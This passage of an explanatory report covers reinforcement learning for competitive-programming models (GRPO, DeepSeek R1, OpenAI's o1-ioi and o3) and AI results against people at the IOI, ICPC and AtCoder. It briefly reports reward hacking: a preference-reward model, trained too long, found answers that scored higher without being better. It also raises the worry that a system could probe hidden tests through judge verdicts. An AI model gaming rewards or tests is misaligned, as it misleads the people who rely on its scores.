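Suppose 4 of the 16 programs pass and, ignoring the format reward, a pass gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the passing attempts, including their reasoning, more likely and the failing ones less likely.

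| Attempts that pass, out of 16 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A lone success on a hard problem therefore gets a much stronger push than each of fifteen successes on an easy problem. Some later variants weight successes differently. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation because doing so introduces a bias. The lone success would then count for 0.94 instead of 3.87.

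The model's parameters move in the direction that increases

J = average over the 16 attempts of min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the probability of attempt *i* under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. When Aᵢ is positive, J grows with ρᵢ only until ρᵢ reaches 1 + ε. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement stage for R1, so a passing attempt could become up to 11 times as likely before J stopped increasing. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β, set to 0.001, keeps the penalty for that drift small.

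An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second large model to predict how a half-finished attempt will turn out. DeepSeek considered this a poor fit for long reasoning, since the model being trained may later retract what it wrote at the start. GRPO avoids the prediction by comparing finished attempts.

In each training step, R1-Zero attempted 32 problems 16 times each. Over 10,400 steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts at problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. The run took a little over eight days on 512 GPUs, and DeepSeek puts its cost at $202,000, excluding the base model.

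### What DeepSeek's models learned

As training went on, R1-Zero wrote longer chains of thought. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly occurred early in training, appeared now and then between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

DeepSeek says these habits emerged on their own, which is true in the sense that DeepSeek didn't reward them directly. But the base model's training text already contained plenty of written-out reasoning, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. At training step 8,200, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and both length and performance jumped. Reinforcement learning probably made existing habits much more common, and the higher limit let the model use them at greater length.

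R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built its main model, R1, in several stages, alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected examples. All the models in the table come from the same base model, and DeepSeek rated them on ten Division 2 contests.

| Model | Training after the base model | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|
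| V3 | Conventional training as a chatbot | 1134 |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 1444 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable chains of thought | 1534 |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning on reasoning | 1687 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of them reasoning | 1746 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus a second round of reinforcement learning | 2029 |

The cleanest evidence for reinforcement learning is in the two places where DeepSeek applied it to a model it had already rated. It added 153 points to Dev1 and 283 to Dev3. (DeepSeek calls the last stage's gains in code and mathematics marginal, which fits its other benchmarks better than this one.)

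Fine-tuning also improved scores a lot. Dev1 outscored R1-Zero after training on only a few thousand examples, but those examples were R1-Zero's own correct attempts, cleaned up by people and another model. Once one model has learned a good way of reasoning, others can be trained to copy it with little compute. A 32-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face fine-tuned on R1's solutions to Codeforces problems outscored R1 on the 2024 IOI problems.

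Ficek and colleagues applied a short run of reinforcement learning directly to their smaller model. In 30 steps, its average score on IOI 2025 with one program per problem rose from 130 to about 149 points, a much smaller gain than it got from fine-tuning. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps, so this result provides little evidence about what a long run can do.

DeepSeek also used rewards from a learned model of human preferences, which it needed for tasks like writing. When this training went on too long, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, because the model had found answers that scored higher without being better. Such answers are much harder to find when hidden tests determine the reward. DeepSeek limited the preference rewards to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

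### When every attempt fails

If all 16 attempts fail, as in the first row of the advantage table, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is below 2%. In reinforcement learning, the model therefore learns mostly from problems it can already solve occasionally.

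When none of a model's attempts solve a problem, one remedy is to make more attempts. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) used 32 per problem, after fine-tuning the model on about 6,000 examples. Another remedy is to give credit for partly correct programs, as *RefineRL* (2026) does. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the problems that no attempt solves, so the model doesn't learn from them.

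Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after such training on mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any of *k* samples was correct. The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. This suggests that training made the models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce, but somewhat reduced the variety of their solutions.

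*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replied that many of the base models' extra successes were probably correct final answers reached through faulty reasoning. The trained models did better at every *k* when a sample counted only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. This objection is weaker for contest programming, where a program must pass many hidden tests and can't succeed by guessing a single number. The question remains open. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that the standard method often fails to teach models to solve problems the base model can't, and argues that training needs added structure to do so.

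### OpenAI's models on Codeforces

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which OpenAI's researchers published in February 2025, examines whether strategies designed by people still help once a model has learned to reason. It compares three reasoning systems: o1, o1-ioi and an early version of o3. OpenAI built o1-ioi from o1 as a specialised system for the 2024 IOI, with extra training and a harness that resembles AlphaCode's. The early o3 is a general model with more reinforcement learning than o1.

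The models competed in simulations of twelve Codeforces contests from December 2023 to August 2024, all later than the models' training data, with ten submissions allowed per problem. The table includes o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, and GPT-4o as the baseline.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
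| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the example tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

By the Elo formula, GPT-4o would finish ahead of o1 less than 1% of the time. Specialisation then raised o1's rating by 541 points. Extra training added 134 of these, running the example tests (the simplest part of the harness) added 285, and the rest of the harness added 122. The o3 model was rated 510 points above the full o1-ioi system, enough to finish ahead of it about 95% of the time.

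OpenAI's researchers also list o3's result on every problem. The results add up to 73 of 102 problems solved, 62 of them on the first submission. o3 solved 37 of the 38 problems rated below 2000 and 33 of the 40 rated from 2000 to 2999, but only 3 of the 24 rated 3000 or higher. The researchers estimated that o3 would rank among the top 200 active competitors. The best humans in these contests solved more than 85% of the problems they faced, while o3 solved 72%.

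The same list shows how much o3's rating depended on its learned scoring function, which chose the submissions from 1,162 samples per problem. A single random sample for each problem would have solved about 46 of the 102 problems on average, and ten random samples about 62. With the scoring function, o3 solved 73. A perfect choice would have solved 79, because no sample was correct on the other 23. The model was therefore strong even with one sample per problem, but its rating of 2724 also depended on a large search. OpenAI had also used a learned scoring function to choose among o1's answers to a mathematics exam, so the method was not specific to programming contests.

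### o1-ioi at the 2024 olympiad

To build o1-ioi, OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems. The model practised writing and running C++ programs and learned the olympiad's submission format. It could test a program and revise it within a single chain of thought.

The harness began by splitting each problem into its subtasks, to take advantage of the IOI's partial credit. It wrote a separate version of the problem statement for each one, with all information about the others removed, and the model generated 10,000 samples per subtask. (Elsewhere in the paper the figure is 10,000 per problem.)

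The harness clustered the samples by their outputs on test inputs, as AlphaCode had. The model wrote programs to generate random inputs and other programs to check that an input obeyed the subtask's limits. For each subtask, the harness collected 256 inputs that passed at least 75% of these checkers.

Each sample then received a score based on a learned estimate of its quality, with deductions for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the example tests. A cluster's score was the average of its samples' scores, minus a penalty for every submission already made from it. The penalty made the system try a different idea when the first one failed. OpenAI's researchers set the weights by simulating earlier olympiads with many random settings and keeping the settings that worked.

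The harness submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest down and each time submitting the best program from the best cluster. Once it had solved a subtask, it used that solution to check candidates for harder ones. For example, in the Backspace problem, a program that has earned full marks for strings of up to 20 letters gives reliable answers for short strings. Any candidate for the full problem that disagrees with it on a short string must be wrong, so the harness can discard that candidate without using a submission.

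o1-ioi took part in the olympiad itself, under the same time and submission limits as the students. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal. Fifty random samples per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the elaborate selection was worth 57 points.

OpenAI then removed the submission limit. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, the same model scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. No contestant could do this, because it in effect uses the official grader to select programs. But the score shows that o1-ioi had generated much better programs than the ones picked by its selection strategy, a difference of about 149 points.

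A member of OpenAI's reasoning team, who uses the Codeforces handle yummy, posted the programs that scored 362.14. The program for Nile earned full marks, while those for the other five problems earned between 30 and 79.64 points. A commenter noted that the 44 points for Hieroglyphs would have placed fourth among the human contestants on that problem. Another suspected that the program for Message used a flawed idea that the grader had accepted after thousands of tries, but later concluded that the program was correct.

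### o3 on the same problems

OpenAI later ran o3 on the six problems with a much simpler method. The model wrote 1,024 samples for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, on the theory that longer reasoning tends to produce better programs. This method used no clustering and did not split the problems into subtasks.

| System | Submissions per problem | Choice of programs | Score |
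|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | random (average) | 156 |
| o1-ioi, live | 50 | hand-built strategy | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | none needed | 362.14 |
| o3, after the event | 50 | most computation | 395.64 |

o3 scored more with 50 submissions than o1-ioi had with 10,000. Saengja, who won a bronze medal at the 2013 IOI, suggests in *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming* that o1-ioi already had the solutions somewhere "very deep" and that further reinforcement learning brought them to the surface. This explains most of the improvement well, but it is less clear that it explains the last 33 points, which o1-ioi did not get in 10,000 submissions.

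OpenAI's researchers report that o3 learned during training to check its own programs. On problems where it was hard to tell whether a program was right, o3 often wrote a second program that used brute force, which was far too slow to submit but easy to get right. It then ran both on small inputs and compared the answers. For Backspace, the slow program would try every combination of typing and erasing. If the two programs disagreed on some string of five letters, the fast one would have a bug.

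"Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models" includes an example from a problem about strings. o3's test code generates random strings of up to four letters, using only *a* and *b*, and runs both the brute-force and the optimized solution on each. If the answers differ, it prints the string and both answers so that the model can look for the mistake. All the tests pass in this example.

Competitive programmers routinely do this and call it stress testing. When someone asked in September 2024 whether o1-ioi did it, yummy described the harness's selection strategy and added that it would be "super cool" if a model could one day stress test without human heuristics. o3 did so within months and could use what it found to repair the program, whereas o1-ioi's harness could only choose among finished programs.

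OpenAI's researchers do not report how often o3 used stress testing or how well the model scored without it, so the technique's contribution to o3's score is unknown. They describe stress testing as a strategy that o3 discovered, but human programmers have written about it for years, and the model could have learned it from their writing before reinforcement learning made its use routine.

Other researchers have trained models to check their own work on purpose. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) rewards a model for predicting what a program will print, so that it can check its own code by reasoning alone. *RefineRL* trains models to check their solutions skeptically and revise them. With this method and 16 attempts, a model with 4 billion parameters performed about as well as one with 235 billion. Self-checking matters most when a model gets no verdicts from a judge,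 as in Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a benchmark on which two general models had perfect scores by November 2026.

### Was it reinforcement learning alone?

OpenAI's researchers conclude that "large-scale RL training alone" can reach the top level in coding, and that the strategies o3 learned removed the need for hand-built ones. The second claim holds up reasonably well for the IOI. Hand-built selection raised o1-ioi's score by 57 points over random choice. With a very simple selection rule, o3 scored 183 points more than the complete o1-ioi system, so its improvement did not come from a more elaborate harness.

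Several things changed between o1 and o3 at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. The researchers do not say whether the two models started from the same base model. The version of o3 tested on the IOI problems was also later than the one rated 2724, and its training included newer data. The researchers say that this data ended before the olympiad and that a search found none of the problems in it. A better base model or better data could still explain part of the gain.

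OpenAI did not disclose how much computation o1-ioi or o3 used. When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had increased both training compute and reasoning at test time by "an additional order of magnitude". The 1,024 samples o3 generated per problem may therefore have taken more computation than their number suggests. If each chain of thought was ten times as long as o1-ioi's, they took about as much as 10,000 of o1-ioi's samples. The claim that reinforcement learning works would still stand, but the result would be partly due to using more computation.

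The two models were also tested under different conditions. OpenAI had to fix o1-ioi's strategy before the olympiad, using weights tuned on earlier years. It tested o3 months later, on problems whose answers and scoring were public, and could have tried several selection rules before choosing one. There is no sign that it did, and o3 scored about 36 points above the gold threshold, so some luck might not have changed the result. A live result would still be stronger evidence.

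Two missing experiments would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of how submissions were selected. Running o3 with o1-ioi's full harness would show whether hand-built selection still added anything. The ranking results on Codeforces suggest that choosing well among samples still added about 11 solved problems out of 102. Running o1-ioi with o3's rule of submitting the samples that used the most computation might have scored well above the 156 points from random selection, in which case less of the gain would be due to o3 itself.

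In March 2025 Hugging Face ran a partial outside check, testing more than 40 models on the same six problems. It split the problems into subtasks and submitted 50 programs per problem in an order similar to o1-ioi's. Within each subtask it preferred the longest answers, much like OpenAI's rule for o3. No model reached a medal, though o1 came very close to bronze. That put o1 about where o1-ioi had finished, even though it lacked the olympiad training and Hugging Face generated only 50 samples per subtask. Hugging Face may have used a newer version of o1, but the result makes it doubtful that o1-ioi's specialisation helped much at the IOI. It also suggests that simple selection rules alone could not have earned gold for a model of o1's strength.

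DeepSeek's ratings remain the better evidence that reinforcement learning itself improves contest programming, because they hold the base model fixed. The gains of 153 and 283 points are smaller than the 510-point gain from o1-ioi to o3, perhaps because of OpenAI's larger training runs or the other changes. OpenAI tested its own conclusion live at the 2025 IOI, where it entered general models with no olympiad-specific training and used a much lighter harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025).

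## How have AI systems done in live contests against people?

Between July 2025 and July 2026, AI systems competed with people at the IOI, the ICPC World Finals and both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. Live contests, unlike the simulations behind most AI ratings, give little reason to suspect that solutions were leaked or methods were chosen after the fact. The last column of the table shows where each system's result would have placed among the human entrants.

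| Contest | Developer | AI result | Best human result | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2025 | OpenAI | 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion points | 2nd |
| IOI, July–August 2025 | OpenAI | 533.29 points | 591.23 points | 6th |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | OpenAI | 12 problems | 11 problems | 1st |
| ICPC World Finals, September 2025 | Google DeepMind | 10 problems | 11 problems | 2nd |
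| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | Sakana AI | – | – | 1st |
| AtCoder heuristic final, July 2026 | OpenAI | – | – | 1st |
| AtCoder algorithmic final, July 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 points | 4,300 points | 1st |

### The 2025 olympiad in informatics

In 2024, o1-ioi finished about 147 points below the IOI's gold threshold, while OpenAI's 2025 entry finished about 95 points above it. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2025 entry's score as 533.29 out of 600, with full marks on three problems and 93, 75.29 and 65 points on the others. The winner, Hengxi Liu, earned full marks on five problems and 91.23 points on the sixth, where OpenAI's system also lost the most points. The official statistics of IOI (2025) list 330 contestants and 28 gold medals, and five of those contestants outscored OpenAI's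 system.

In OpenAI's system for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), several general reasoning models wrote the programs, and another model and a simple heuristic chose which ones to submit. The system had the same time and submission limits as the students. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the strongest of the models had just earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad and was used unchanged at the IOI. Brown thought that a year later a model might do better on its own than inside any harness the team could design.

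The students competed in Sucre, Bolivia, but OpenAI entered online. According to committee minutes published by IOI (2025), one AI company took part on site, where IOI staff could check that its system had no internet access and no meaningful human help. Two others took part remotely, starting an hour after the students on each day, and for them the olympiad relied on what the minutes call the "honour system". So nobody outside OpenAI confirmed that its system worked without human help. There is no sign that anyone helped it, but the score would not show whether a person had chosen among its programs.

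The committee tried to make this clear to the public. The terms it drafted required companies to wait a week after the closing ceremony and get the IOI's approval before publishing a result, and required online entrants to state that nobody had verified or supervised their participation. The Decoder's article on OpenAI's announcement mentions the online track and the limits on time and submissions, but not the lack of supervision.

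Some committee members had doubts about the arrangement. Benjamin Burton, from Australia, recalled the backlash that the mathematical olympiad had faced over AI companies and hoped that AI would not "chew up the headlines". Others accepted that people would inevitably run AI systems on the problems after the contest, but thought that having AI compete at the same time as the students was very different.

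Students kept the top score at the IOI for only one more year. In August 2026, the specialised system that Ficek and colleagues built at NVIDIA scored 535.4, while the best contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

### The 2025 university finals

The ICPC World Finals took place in Baku, Azerbaijan, on 4 September 2025, with 139 teams. According to the contest archive CPHOF (2025), St. Petersburg State University came first with 11 of the 12 problems solved and 1,478 penalty minutes, and the University of Tokyo came second with 10 solved and 1,116 penalty minutes.

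OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. It received them in the same PDF as the teams and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said in a statement, reprinted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that the company had not trained any model specifically for the contest. GPT-5, which was already publicly available, and an experimental reasoning model both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 wrote a correct program for 11 problems, and the system's first submission for each of them passed. The experimental model solved the twelfth on the system's ninth submission.

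Ahmed El-Kishky, who led the research, said in an interview that both models tried each problem several times. Crouse (2025), in *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*, reports from the same interview that the experimental model solved the last problem on its second attempt. This is consistent with nine submissions if the first seven came from GPT-5.

Rohaninejad also said that the system had "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". Two models wrote programs and one picked among them, which is still a harness, though a much simpler one than o1-ioi's. The models could also compile and test their code before submitting it. El-Kishky confirmed to Willison that the models had an environment for running code, without internet access.

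The eight wrong submissions would have added 160 penalty minutes to a human team's total, but they could not have changed the system's place, because no team solved as many problems. The number was also modest compared with the students' attempts. On the scoreboard of ICPC (2025), the team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology solved nine problems with 20 submissions. OpenAI's system solved twelve with the same number.

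Google DeepMind's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved 10 problems, eight within 45 minutes and two more within three hours, for a combined time of 677 minutes. It competed remotely and started 10 minutes after the human teams, according to Lin and Cheng (2025) in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*.

Gemini's result would still rank second even if its 677 minutes leave out penalties for wrong attempts and the delay before it started. A commenter on a Codeforces post by jonathanirvings (2025) counted 17 submissions for the 10 problems, which means at most seven wrong attempts and 140 penalty minutes. Counting from the teams' start instead of Gemini's own would add 10 minutes per problem, or 100 in all. With both additions, the total would be at most 917 minutes, still well below Tokyo's 1,116.

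Several Gemini agents worked on each problem. Each agent proposed a solution and ran code and tests in a terminal, and the agents then used all the attempts to improve their solutions. Google DeepMind had trained the model with reinforcement learning on very hard programming problems, although Lin and Cheng attribute the result to general advances in training and reasoning. They add that a similar version reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2023 and 2024 finals, but those were internal tests on old problems.

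Both AI systems solved problem C, which no university team solved. St. Petersburg solved 11 problems, so it must have solved all the others, including the two that Gemini missed. Commenters on jonathanirvings's post understood OpenAI to have said that GPT-5 solved C. If so, the St. Petersburg students also solved the problem that took OpenAI's system nine submissions.

Accounts of the conditions differ. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest* says the AI entrants had the same test cases, memory limits and hardware as the teams. But a Codeforces commenter quoted a statement that OpenAI "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment" and used a special test environment added to the local judge. The most likely explanation is that the judge ran everyone's programs the same way, while OpenAI's models wrote theirs on whatever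 computers the company chose.

One commenter worried that an AI system could learn the hidden tests by making many submissions and reading the verdicts. Another replied that the ICPC reveals only the kind of failure, not which test failed, and that the systems had made few submissions anyway. This reply answers the worry well, but it doesn't address how many programs the models wrote and discarded before submitting one. The ICPC did not examine this. According to a note under Lin and Cheng's article, it confirmed that Gemini's solutions were complete and accepted, but did not review the system, the process or the model.

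### Two years of heuristic contests

AtCoder's heuristic contests test a different skill because they reward steady improvement of an imperfect answer. At the World Tour Finals in July 2025, OpenAI's model ran for ten hours without human help and came second. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee known as Psyho, won by about 9.5%. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) gives the model's score as about 1.65 trillion points and Dębiak's as 1.81 trillion. According to Understanding AI, the model had led for most of the contest. It finished ahead of the other ten or eleven human finalists (the two accounts differ on the number).

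The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* notes that OpenAI did not name the model, but heise online reports that it was comparable to o3. A percentage lead in points is a poor measure of skill in such a contest because each problem has its own scoring formula. A 9.5% lead may take an hour's work on one problem and be impossible on another.

ALE-Agent, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, was the first AI system to win a heuristic contest. It is a specialised system that calls other companies' language models. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes the agent's first two live contests, which it entered in 2025 with AtCoder's permission and under the same rules as more than 1,000 people. The agent came 154th in one and 21st in the other. At the time, it used Google's Gemini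 2.5 Pro, with prompts describing algorithms and techniques that often work in these contests.

Sakana AI attributes ALE-Agent's 21st place largely to the number of attempts it made. In four hours a person might revise a program a dozen times, while a model can make about 100 revisions, and ALE-Agent also generated hundreds or thousands of alternative solutions. It did worse in two-week contests, where people also have time for many revisions. It sometimes failed to fix bugs, and it repeatedly exceeded the time limit because it misjudged how slow its programs were.

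The agent was especially good at simulated annealing, a standard method in these contests. The program starts with some solution and keeps making small random changes. It accepts every change that raises the score. It accepts a change that lowers the score by *d* with probability

e^(−d/T)

where *T*, the "temperature", falls as the program runs. When *T* is 100, the program accepts a loss of 10 points about 90% of the time. When *T* is 2, it does so less than 1% of the time. Early on, the program can therefore leave a mediocre solution that no small change would improve, and later it settles on a good one. The contestant's main task is to choose changes that lead somewhere useful. In the contest where ALE-Agent came 21st, a more varied set of changes had lifted it from 82nd.

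On 14 December 2025 the agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, a four-hour contest with 804 participants. The problem was to plan the growth of an apple business over 500 steps. Some machines produce apples, others build apple machines, and others build those builders. The program must decide which machines to upgrade and when.

A simplified version shows why the order matters. A machine that makes one apple per step makes 500 apples in 500 steps. If another machine instead builds one apple machine per step, and each new machine starts work on the following step, the new machines make 499 + 498 + … + 1 = 124,750 apples in the same time. However, a machine-building machine bought near the end has too little time left to recover its price.

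The problem setters expected contestants to compare many overall plans quickly and then refine the best ones by simulated annealing. ALE-Agent also built a plan first and refined it by annealing, but some of its annealing changes rebuilt large parts of the plan at once. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, told Sakana AI that small changes rarely help a program switch from one overall strategy to another. The human runner-up, yosupo, also used large changes.

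ALE-Agent also valued machines that were not yet working as if they already were. Otherwise, a method that builds a plan by taking the best-looking step each time would neglect investments that pay off only after several more purchases. Sakana AI calls this way of valuing machines "virtual power" and describes the agent's algorithm as novel. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models and did not foresee the agent's annealing method. But he thought that people were still better at building the initial plan, and that the agent had won by trying so many things.

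Over all its AtCoder heuristic contests, ALE-Agent had a virtual rating of 2592, which would place it 66th among active users despite the win. An entrant whose results vary a good deal can win one contest and still rank below many people on average.

By July 2026, AtCoder was finding it harder to set a contest that people could win. According to Understanding AI, the organisers of that year's heuristic final chose a problem designed to favour humans, but OpenAI's system still "completely demolished human competitors", in Dębiak's words. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), the contest ran over two days, with no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00 and at least five minutes between submissions. AtCoder then decided the final ranking by testing each contestant's last program on new inputs, so that nobody could win with a program that suited only the inputs used during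 the contest.

Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the AI system's score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. Measuring the margin in working time is more useful than giving it as a percentage of points. His guess also suggests that the system's advantage was at least partly speed, since he thought people could eventually match its score.

### The algorithmic final of July 2026

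The day after the heuristic contest ended, OpenAI's system entered the algorithmic division. Understanding AI writes that the company's models had not been good enough to compete in that division a year earlier.

The human field was as strong as any in competitive programming. AtCoder invited the 12 people who had earned the most points in its 2025 Grand Contests, which gave points only to the top 30 finishers. The final was therefore a better test against the best human programmers than the two student contests were.

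AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. Contestants learned during the contest whether each submission was correct. The ranking went by points, then by time, with five minutes added for each wrong attempt. AtCoder also opened the same problems to the public in an unrated contest, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026).

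OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The best human, with the handle tour1st, scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that no finalist solved problems C or E. The other three are worth 4,300 points in total, so tour1st solved every problem that any finalist did.

The final score makes the contest look more one-sided than it was. The system solved problems A, B and C quickly, but after two hours it had made several failed attempts at D and E. It had 3,300 points by then, and no human had solved more than one problem. It solved D after about three hours, which brought it to 5,800 points. Without D and E, it would have finished behind tour1st, who also solved D. Solving D was enough for the system to win, and solving E later increased its margin.

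Dębiak, who followed the contest publicly, saw this persistence as new. Earlier systems had found a correct solution quickly or not at all, while this one kept working and eventually succeeded.

Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, was also surprised, having expected the system to solve everything. Minaiev said during the broadcast that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. The system had usually solved all the problems in earlier contests in less than an hour. Minaiev described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, inside a small harness that let it use more computation during the contest. It had no internet access. Minaiev estimated that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

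AtCoder offered a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen in each division, on top of the first prize of 1,000,000 yen, for a winner who also beat the AI system. Nobody earned it in either division. At the ceremony, the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards instead.

### What "the same conditions" leaves out

In these contests, the AI systems mostly had the same problems, time limit, judge and number of submissions as people, but they used different computing hardware to work out their answers. Companies usually say that their systems competed under the same conditions as people.

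heise online wrote that everyone at AtCoder's 2025 heuristic final worked on identical hardware provided by AtCoder. This can hardly include the hardware that ran OpenAI's model, since a model like o3 needs far more computing power than a contestant's machine has. It more plausibly refers to the machines that ran the submitted programs. Equal treatment there matters, because a faster machine would let a slow program pass, but it places no limit on how much computation goes into writing the program.

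Samadi and colleagues point out that OpenAI disclosed neither the computation nor the method behind its IOI 2025 score. Their system, which they tested on the same problems after the olympiad, gives some idea of how much computation a gold-medal score might take. It generated 5,000 programs per subtask with an openly available model and scored 446.75, just enough for gold. Writing the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, and ranking them took about as many. Doing both within the olympiad's ten hours would require generating about 400,000 tokens per second. OpenAI's models were stronger and may have needed far fewer attempts.

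Unlike the other developers, Sakana AI reported its system's model usage and cost. It said that ALE-Agent made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the four-hour contest it won, or about 20 a minute, at a cost of about $1,300. That is expensive for an amateur contest but cheap for four hours of work at the level of the best of 804 participants.

How much the hardware matters depends on what decided the contest. Gemini solved eight problems in 45 minutes at the ICPC partly because it could work on all twelve at once. If time penalties decided the contest, one could reasonably call the comparison unfair, as with AlphaCode's simulated contests. But OpenAI's system won at the ICPC and in AtCoder's algorithmic final by solving more problems, so no adjustment to the human contestants' time penalties would have changed the order.

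More hardware can also help a system solve more problems, because generating more samples makes it more likely to find a rare correct program. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often the 2026 system would have solved problem D with a tenth of the computation. Its victory is good evidence of what OpenAI could do in seven hours with the resources it chose, but weaker evidence of what a single run of the model available to customers can do.

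Giving people and programs the same time limit does not remove the effect of human fatigue. Dębiak won in 2025 after hardly sleeping during three days of competitions. The overnight ban on submissions in 2026 gave people a chance to rest, but such a ban does not by itself stop a program from working through the night. Endurance is part of what makes a machine useful, so it is fair to let it count when testing who can produce the best program by a deadline. The case for counting it is weaker when testing who is better at inventing algorithms.

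Some organisers received money from the companies whose AI systems they were judging. AtCoder's announcement on Codeforces named OpenAI as both a sponsor of the 2025 finals and the provider of the AI entrant, and OpenAI also sponsored the 2026 event. The IOI committee's 2025 minutes record "substantial" payments from AI companies, but the exact amounts were kept private. The IOI 2025 conference programme includes a "Sponsor Talk" by two OpenAI employees, titled "From Competitive Programming to AI Reasoning Models".

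Sponsorship probably had little effect on the scores. Automatic judges decide whether a program is correct, and AtCoder's organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour the human contestants. Sponsorship could more easily affect the terms of entry, such as whether a company has to compete on site or disclose its hardware. When the IOI committee first discussed this in 2025, its president said that the companies had signed no agreements and that only the on-site entrant had a protocol to follow.

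Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from the companies' announcements and their employees' posts. The organisers can confirm that a program passed, but generally not which model wrote it, how many other programs the company discarded, or whether anyone intervened. A company can also choose not to publish a poor result. Three AI companies took part in IOI 2025, and the terms the committee drafted restricted what they could publish but did not require them to publish anything. ALE-Agent, by contrast, competes under a public AtCoder account, where anyone can see its other results as well as its win.

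## How far can an AI's Codeforces rating be trusted?

Developers usually run a model on past contests and calculate the Codeforces rating its results would have earned, as OpenAI did to get o3's 2724. There is seldom an actual account with the announced rating. The calculation is simple, but the result depends on which contests the developers choose, which rules they keep, whether the model has seen the problems before, and how honest the human contestants were.

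### From a place to a rating

*CodeElo*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, and Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Solvita*, use nearly the same procedure. (Solvita is a harness in which four AI agents plan, write, test and attack a solution.) The steps are:

1. Run the model on every problem of a past round and submit its programs to the Codeforces judge.
2. Insert the model's result into the human standings and count how many people finished ahead of it.
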